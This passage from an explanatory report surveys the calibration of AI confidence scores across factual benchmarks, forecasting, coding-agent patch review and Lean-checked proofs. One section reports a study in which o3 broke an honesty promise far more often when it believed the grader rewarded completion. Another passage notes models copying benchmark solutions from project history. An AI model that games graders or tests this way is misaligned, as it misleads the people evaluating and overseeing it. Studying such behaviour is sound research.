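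The method worked well in Damani and colleagues' experiments with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the Brier penalty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63% and 62%. On kinds of questions absent from the training, the new method was still better, but its ECE was about 0.2. As with AlphaFold, calibration learned on one set of outputs transferred only partly to another.

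This reward requires knowing *y*. It can be used for exam questions and for research that a program or experiment can verify, but it doesn't provide ground truth where none is available.

### Tests of knowledge and image reading

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that penalized wrong answers. It contained 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one, and declining earned nothing. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the highest score was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

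Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision that removed questions that had become too easy, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

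The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out the right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. The published figures are enough to work out the rest for two of the leading models. Figures marked "about" are calculated and rounded.

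| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Excluding partly right answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Fable 5.1 is more useful if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is more useful.

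Declining to answer is a confidence score with only two values. The hallucination rate doesn't account for correct answers a model withholds by declining, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. An AUROC can't be calculated from these results because they don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly.

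Newer models aren't always more likely to decline questions when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar change in Opus 5, which answered more often when uncertain and had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from the previous version.

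Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They measured calibration error much as ECE does, but squared the gaps before averaging and took the square root at the end, which gives large gaps more weight. The last column below, calculated for comparison, shows the error that a model of the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

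| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always "100% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

The first three did little better than a model that always reported 100% confidence, but GPT-5 did considerably better. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) includes another model with an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of only 34%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy but more than twice the calibration error, so calibration doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

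These models date from 2024 and 2025. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 has since reached 59.1% accuracy on the exam. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 41% even if it always claimed to be certain, which is lower than GPT-5's. Calibration error on this exam can therefore fall because models answer more questions correctly, even if they get no better at telling which of their answers are right.

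The exam also exaggerates overconfidence. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions on which models are confidently wrong. A model that was perfectly calibrated on all the submitted questions would look overconfident on the accepted ones. An audit cited in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 29% of the biology and chemistry questions have untrustworthy official answers. Where the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gave the correct one would lose marks for both accuracy and calibration.

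Lau and colleagues built a benchmark of 161 tasks that involve reading a scientific image, such as a gel, a microscope picture or a map of a plasmid (a small loop of DNA). At least two experts had to agree on each answer, and specialists find the tasks straightforward. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right when they worked from the image alone.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct" and 5 meant that little meaningful uncertainty remained. Even for the best model, at most 30% of answers rated 4 or 5 were right. Two of the nine models gave these ratings to more than 96% of their answers, leaving almost no lower-rated answers for comparison. For the other seven, answers rated 4 or 5 were right more often than lower-rated ones by about 6 to 20 percentage points. The ratings therefore distinguished right answers from wrong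 ones somewhat, but were very poorly calibrated. A laboratory that required even 50% accuracy could not accept any group of answers based on these ratings.

With software for cropping, enlarging and measuring the images, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24% to 66%. Lau and colleagues collected the confidence ratings without such tools, so the 30% figure doesn't show how well a tool-using agent would rate its own work. Repeated attempts would have exposed some of the errors. Without tools, the best models got about 40% of the tasks right at least once in three attempts, but fewer than 17% right all three times.

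### Forecasts of events

Language models have done much better at putting probabilities on future events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and people on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

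Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the other side gave it, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 1.003 times. This kind of score rewards both calibration and discrimination. The models could not have memorised the outcomes, because nobody knew them in advance.

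The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a second, weaker comparison, between AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, and that only a statistical extrapolation connects them to the present. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat. Good Judgment has a stake because its business is superforecasting, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots answered the same questions.

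Models match professionals here but are very overconfident about images, probably in part because the forecasting bots are whole systems. Their builders can search for news, run a model many times, average the results and correct known biases. Combining ten bots cancels some of the remaining errors, and these ten were the best of a larger field. The VIALS ratings came from single models without such help.

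The tasks also differ. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event, often with a base rate from past events. A model rating its own answer has to estimate the chance that its reasoning contains a mistake it missed, since it would usually have corrected any it noticed. The forecasting results therefore show that AI systems can produce informative probabilities under favourable conditions, but a percentage at the end of a research report may not be informative. Forecasts can go badly wrong on unfamiliar kinds of question, as they did on Khaitan and colleagues' open conjectures.

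### Is the stated number sincere?

A stated percentage could be wrong because the model has poor information about its own errors, or because training taught it to write a number that doesn't reflect the information it has. One way to tell which is to check whether the model acts on the number.

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts, one after another, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Before each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. The decisions roughly maximised expected benefit given the stated probabilities, allowing for some aversion to risk, which is evidence that those probabilities informed the models' choices. The models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, lost potential earnings mainly because the probabilities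 were too high. Their average estimates stayed above 50% even after they had seen themselves fail half the time.

One result fits less well. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts, though its stated probabilities fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the failures affected the model's decisions more than its stated probabilities.

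Training could create a gap between a model's stated confidence and its chance of being right. Under a Brier penalty, the model does best by reporting the probability that the *grader* will mark the answer right, which equals the probability that it is right only if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of a pass is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so a model that has learned this pattern gets the highest expected reward by stating 72%. If the grader passed answers simply because they were confident, the model would do best by stating 100%.

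Models do learn such habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

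| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version was more honest than the early one under one belief and much less honest under the other, so the result of an honesty test would have depended on what it believed about the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

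The experiment measured broken promises and, in other tests, coding style, but not stated confidence. Models that have had safety training may also behave differently. But a model can adjust a percentage to suit a grader as easily as it can break a promise. The same design could test this by giving one copy of a model the belief that graders reward high confidence and another the belief that they reward accurate confidence, then comparing the percentages they state for the same answers. If the percentages differed, good calibration on graded questions would be weak evidence of good calibration on questions where the model expects no grader, or expects one that can't tell whether the answer is right.

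Scores based on repeated answers or internal activations are harder for a model to skew in this way, because it doesn't write the number itself. But training that rewards consistency can make a model repeat the same mistake, and a probe of its activations is limited by the quality of the labels researchers used to fit it.

### What readers infer from the prose

Most people who use language models never see a confidence score and judge an answer by how it sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistently they gave the same answer when asked again. The models usually sounded decisive even when their repeated answers contradicted each other.

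*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence, taken from their token probabilities. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the explanations that the models wrote by default, participants overestimated how often the answers were right, and they were worse than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident but didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

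The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" for answers with low probabilities. Both gaps became smaller. Some of the models' apparent inability to recognize their own errors therefore comes from explanations that don't reflect the information in their probabilities. Readers of a long AI-written report are especially exposed to this problem, because the report can explain every claim fluently whether or not the claim is well founded.

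## How far can stated confidence in AI-written code be trusted?

Code is one of the easiest kinds of AI output on which to check a confidence score, because anyone with a set of tests can quickly find out whether a program passes them. Coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run commands, often write more changes than a team can review. With good confidence scores, the team could accept the high-scoring changes and read only the rest.

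*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could supply them. The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real software projects. Each task describes a bug or a missing feature, and hidden tests determine whether the agent's patch (its changes to the code) solves it. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches.

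For each patch, another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. The researchers asked for this estimate before the work began, at three points during it, and after the patch was finished. In a variant of the final estimate, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving a number. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it.

| Model and true success rate | When it gave the estimate | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
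|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | Looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
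| | Looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All nine averages are far too high. In the ordinary reviews, 72% of the patches that failed got an estimate of at least 70%.

Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents tell good patches from bad ones. For all three models, the AUROC was lower for ordinary reviews than for estimates made before any code was written. The differences are small enough to be chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews runs from 0.46 to 0.70, but one would expect seeing the patch to raise the AUROC.

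Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. The reviewing agent saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Looking for bugs sometimes corrected this overconfidence. When a one-line patch added a field to the data fetched by a library catalogue program, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the field and estimated 25%, and the patch failed.

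Estimates made during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and was 61% for the finished patches. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the patch eventually worked.

Barkan and colleagues, who ran the contract experiment described in the previous section, also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every command they ran on 499 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But it also rose slowly on the other tasks, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the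 rest.

The two studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during the work. They used different models and tasks, and the question also differed because Kaddour and colleagues prompted the agent to consider signs of confusion. If a prompt's wording can move average confidence by tens of points, readers can infer little about the code from that average.

### Calibrated scores that don't pick out the working code

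Overconfidence is easy to remove when outcomes are known. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which uses scores with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. That figure probably overstates the improvement. With 100 tasks, chance alone would typically put the observed success rate about four percentage points away from even a perfect forecast, so an ECE of 0.01 suggests the researchers fitted the curve to the same tasks they tested it on. Even so, one would expect a large improvement from any reasonable correction.

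The correction preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Suppose such scores had just two values, each covering half of the patches. With a success rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.58, the two values would be about 0.42 and 0.28. Each would match the actual success rate of its half, but a team that needed even a 50% chance of success still couldn't accept a single patch unread. The Brier score would be 0.222, only slightly better than the 0.228 from giving every patch a score of 0.35, as system A did in the first section's example.

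Choosing a scoring method by its ECE can therefore be a mistake. Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods on GPT-5.2-Codex, including combinations of the estimates made before and after the work. The bug search had the lowest ECE, 0.30, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.55. Taking the higher of the two estimates had the highest ECE, 0.44, and the highest AUROC, 0.68. If those differences are real, the method with the worst calibration is the best one to use, because rescaling can correct its scores afterwards.

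For this model, the bug search lowered the estimates by nearly the same amount whether patches worked (about 11 points) or failed (about 12), so it did little to distinguish between them. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more on the failures (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). That would make the estimates better at distinguishing working patches from failing ones, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug search also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per patch.

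Scores taken from inside the model have the same weakness. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 measures of uncertainty on programs written by four small open models, including some based on token probabilities and on agreement between repeated attempts. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was best throughout. Rescaling made the probabilities much more accurate, but they predicted outcomes little better than the benchmark's overall pass rate. In one task, a model wrote a correct program that compared every pair of items in a list and a wrong one that compared only neighbours, with about the same confidence in both.

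Agreement between runs or between models is also weak evidence of correctness. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes agents that return the same wrong patch on every run. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models' forecasts before the work agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

### Models of mid to late 2026

Newer models have superseded all of these. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rescaling fitted when 35% of patches passed would be badly wrong for a model that passes 80%, while GPT-5.2-Codex's raw average confidence of 73% would be only slightly too low.

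Something like this may have happened already. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' predictions of their own scores with the results of hidden tests on another benchmark, ProgramBench. Each prediction, like pLDDT, estimates quality rather than the probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, often predicting close to 80% whatever the result. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points, and predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Its predictions may be more cautious, or it may have much the same habit of answering "about 80%" but write better code. On one large project, where two models' work scored 7% and 14.5%, both noticed that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%.

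*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports results for newer models as reviewers. Each model gave a verdict on about 1,090 pieces of work. A verdict is a score with two values, so the two error rates are enough to calculate the AUROC in the last column.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.54 |
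| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.51 |

The Claude models accept nearly everything and GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half, but Astra rejects correct work almost as often as wrong work. If half of the submissions were correct, 54% of those Opus 5.5 accepted would be correct, compared with 51% for Astra. Opus 5.5's rejections are more reliable, since about three-quarters of them would be justified. The Claude Opus models have improved with each version. The benchmark concerns work that rests on mistaken assumptions, which may be harder to spot than ordinary bugs, so the figures shouldn't be read as error rates for code review in general.

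### Three standards of correctness

Kaddour and colleagues counted a patch as right if it passed the benchmark's tests, but tests can reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details the task never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the task. For one of these problems, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one of them.

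At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, although Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that leading models could recite some of the original fixes from memory, which helps them pass tests that nobody could pass just by reading the task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some of the patches that Kaddour and colleagues counted as failures were therefore probably right, but too few to account for the reviewers' overconfidence. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks had wrongly failed a good patch from every model, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the reviewers' averages of 73%,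 77% and 61%. Broken tasks also don't explain why the reviewers were poor at telling right patches from wrong ones. If a random 30% of the "failures" were really successes, an observed AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true one of about 0.61.

Tests can also pass code that an open-source project's maintainers, the people who decide which patches to merge, would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

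Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. This may be partly because the issues were old and the usual automatic checks weren't running. But if maintainers accept patches of a certain quality 68% of the time, an accurate score for "a maintainer will accept this" can't be much higher than 0.68 for such patches.

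Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around this standard, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects and mark some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero. In one task, the agent had to replace every handwritten warning in a program with a call to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but a future change to the function would have affected only the first line, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

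Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever else it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged. Cognition's audits often found subtle errors in the merged code, including one security vulnerability.

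Meeting a formal specification is a third standard. A specification defines precisely what a program must do on every permitted input. For a sorting program, it might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, so a program can pass them all and still violate the specification. A patch can also meet the specification but fail a test because of a function's name, or annoy a maintainer because it is unreadable. The specification itself may be incomplete because its author forgot a requirement. If the sorting specification required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

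Code can be judged on more than whether it works. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that earlier work on calibration looked only at whether code functions, not at whether it is secure. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark modelled on the work of senior engineers, an agent that writes working code can still fail for overstating one claim about it or not mentioning a risk. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

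A score calibrated to one of these standards can give the wrong probability for another, and it can also rank patches in the wrong order. If maintainers accept half of all patches that pass the tests, a score of 0.90 for passing corresponds to at most 0.45 for merging. This is easy to correct if the proportion is the same everywhere. But suppose that 95% of an agent's long patches pass the tests and 80% of its short ones, and that maintainers accept 40% of the long patches that pass and 75% of the short ones. Then 38% of the long patches are fit to merge, compared with 60% of the short ones. Scores of 0.95 for long patches and 0.80 for short ones would be perfectly calibrated for the tests but would rank the patches in the wrong order for merging, and no rescaling that preserves the order could fix this. The proportion does vary in practice. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality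 than Anthropic's models, so a conversion based on one company's patches could mislead on another's.

### The value of cheap feedback

Still, outcomes are faster to obtain for code than for most kinds of research. Measuring a pass rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 attempts. A run on SWE-bench Pro takes up to about 15 minutes, so 400 runs need up to about 100 machine-hours, and with enough computers they can finish in an afternoon. Chemists testing predicted crystals and researchers replicating published studies wait far longer for each outcome. Developers can repeat the measurement for every new model, which matters when pass rates change as fast as they did in 2026. They could also use the outcomes to train a model to score patches, much as AlphaFold's developers trained a small part of its network to predict its errors. Kaddour and colleagues used only prompts and suggest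 such training as a next step.

An agent that can run tests also depends less on its own opinion, because it can try a patch, see it fail and repair it before anyone asks how confident it is. Agents showed poor discrimination in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews, but they had to judge code by reading it, which is harder than what most working agents have to do.

Tests that take little effort to run are useful only while passing them is evidence that the code works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Lu and colleagues describe some simple precautions. They run the tests an agent has written on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. They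 also have each task's author try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then write a correct but unusual one to see whether the grading rejects it.

Feedback from maintainers is much slower. FrontierCode's contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task. Maintainers can't read every patch, but they can read a random sample of those that pass the tests, grouped by size, kind of task and the model that wrote them. The share they accept in each group is needed to convert a patch's probability of passing into a probability that it is fit to merge.

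## Do computer-checked proofs make confidence scores unnecessary?

A formal proof covers every case, including inputs that tests would leave untried, and a computer checks each step. Once the check passes, readers don't need a probability that the argument is valid, but they still need to know whether the theorem is the one they care about.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The line below is a complete theorem with its proof.

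```lean
theorem simple (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (h : p → q) : q := h hp
```

The parentheses contain what the theorem takes as given: two propositions *p* and *q*, a proof `hp` of *p*, and a rule `h` that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. The claim is *q*. The proof, after the `:=`, applies `h` to `hp`. Lean confirms that `h` takes proofs of *p*, that `hp` is one, and that the result is a proof of *q*. Lean would reject `h h` because `h` is not a proof of *p*.

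Long proofs contain millions of such steps, so authors use programs called tactics to find them. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel, a much simpler program, checks everything they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. A faulty tactic therefore normally leads to a rejected proof, not a false theorem. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how confident the author was.

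An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step and come back to it later. To catch any that remain, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem depends on. The list should contain only the three standard axioms that Lean's main library, Mathlib, relies on. A `sorry` in the theorem's proof, or in any result it depends on, adds another entry.

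The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which might exploit a bug or change what the theorem's statement means. The strictest check it describes uses a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with Lean's kernel, and verifies whether it proves the user's statement.

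These precautions have caught real problems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text. For a single character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor showed the usual marks of success. However, the trick works only if compiled code replaces part of the proof, and that replacement appears in the list as an extra axiom.

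A bug in the kernel is more serious, because the list of axioms may look normal. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had such a bug. The main protection is a second kernel written independently, because a false theorem would then have to get past both. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented one that can check all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the original. Carneiro also proved parts of the kernel correct.

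### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities, but their only contribution to the proof itself was one line of Lean stating the goal.

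In October the company Axiom Math announced an even longer formal proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite group. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents. The count of declarations below comes from *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, and includes definitions as well as theorems.

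| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof | 129 pages, relying on many earlier results | About 15,000 pages in over 500 articles |
| Time the agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Contents | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas | 2.05 million declarations |

Nobody is going to read either proof from beginning to end, so trust in them has to come from the checking. Anthropic describes several rounds of checking for Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents' platform compiled each theorem separately, taking the results it relied on as given, so two theorems could in principle have relied on each other and both passed. On the night the last piece passed, one agent therefore told the staff that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Over the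 next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and built them as a single project that would fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator then confirmed the statement, and a second kernel, written in another programming language, accepted every declaration. Someone with a 96-core machine can repeat the build in about six hours.

The agents' confidence affected how they used their time, but it could not make the theorem false. They usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. One agent approved a false step because it had cancelled a function on the wrong side of an equation, then withdrew its approval when another objected. If nobody had objected, the agents would have lost time on a proof that the kernel would never accept. Their forecasts were also poor. On the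 morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major component would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

Formalization can also find errors that expert readers missed. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many misprints and forgotten conditions. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem was still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

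Evidence from newly written papers is more limited. According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted, because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors. If a single mistake affected all three papers, there was about a 55% chance that it would occur in papers without Lean code even if the code made no difference.

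### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement expresses the informal theorem, a property called statement faithfulness. A small mistake in the formal statement can make a very hard theorem trivial to prove. For example, someone writing Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) in Lean could make it trivial by leaving in a condition copied from a neighbouring theorem.

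```lean
theorem goldbach_slip (n : ℕ) (h1 : 2 < n) (h2 : Even n) (h3 : Nat.Prime n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q
```

The second line is right, but the first now requires *n* to be greater than 2 (`h1`), even (`h2`) and prime (`h3`). The only even prime is 2, so no number meets all three conditions. The hypotheses contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lean would accept the proof with only standard axioms, and the same argument would also prove that *n* equals *n* + 1.

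One precaution is to ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. The number 4 satisfies `h1` and `h2`, but nothing satisfies all three. However, failing to find an example doesn't always indicate a mistake. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem starts by assuming a counterexample, then derives a contradiction from theorems about a curve constructed from it. The hypotheses of those theorems can never hold, which is harmless because the final theorem doesn't assume a counterexample.

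Collections of formal problems contain subtler mistakes. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system, reports an audit of one such collection. The formal version of a Paul Erdős problem about the smallest triangle among a set of points used signed areas, which can be negative, and allowed a "triangle" to use the same point twice. Two other statements used the wrong version of a quantity from graph theory. When a problem asks for a number, a proof can also pass without solving it if the person or program submitting the proof can edit the definition of the answer. If the problem asks for the largest possible size of something, a prover could define the answer as "the largest possible size" and prove that the two are equal.

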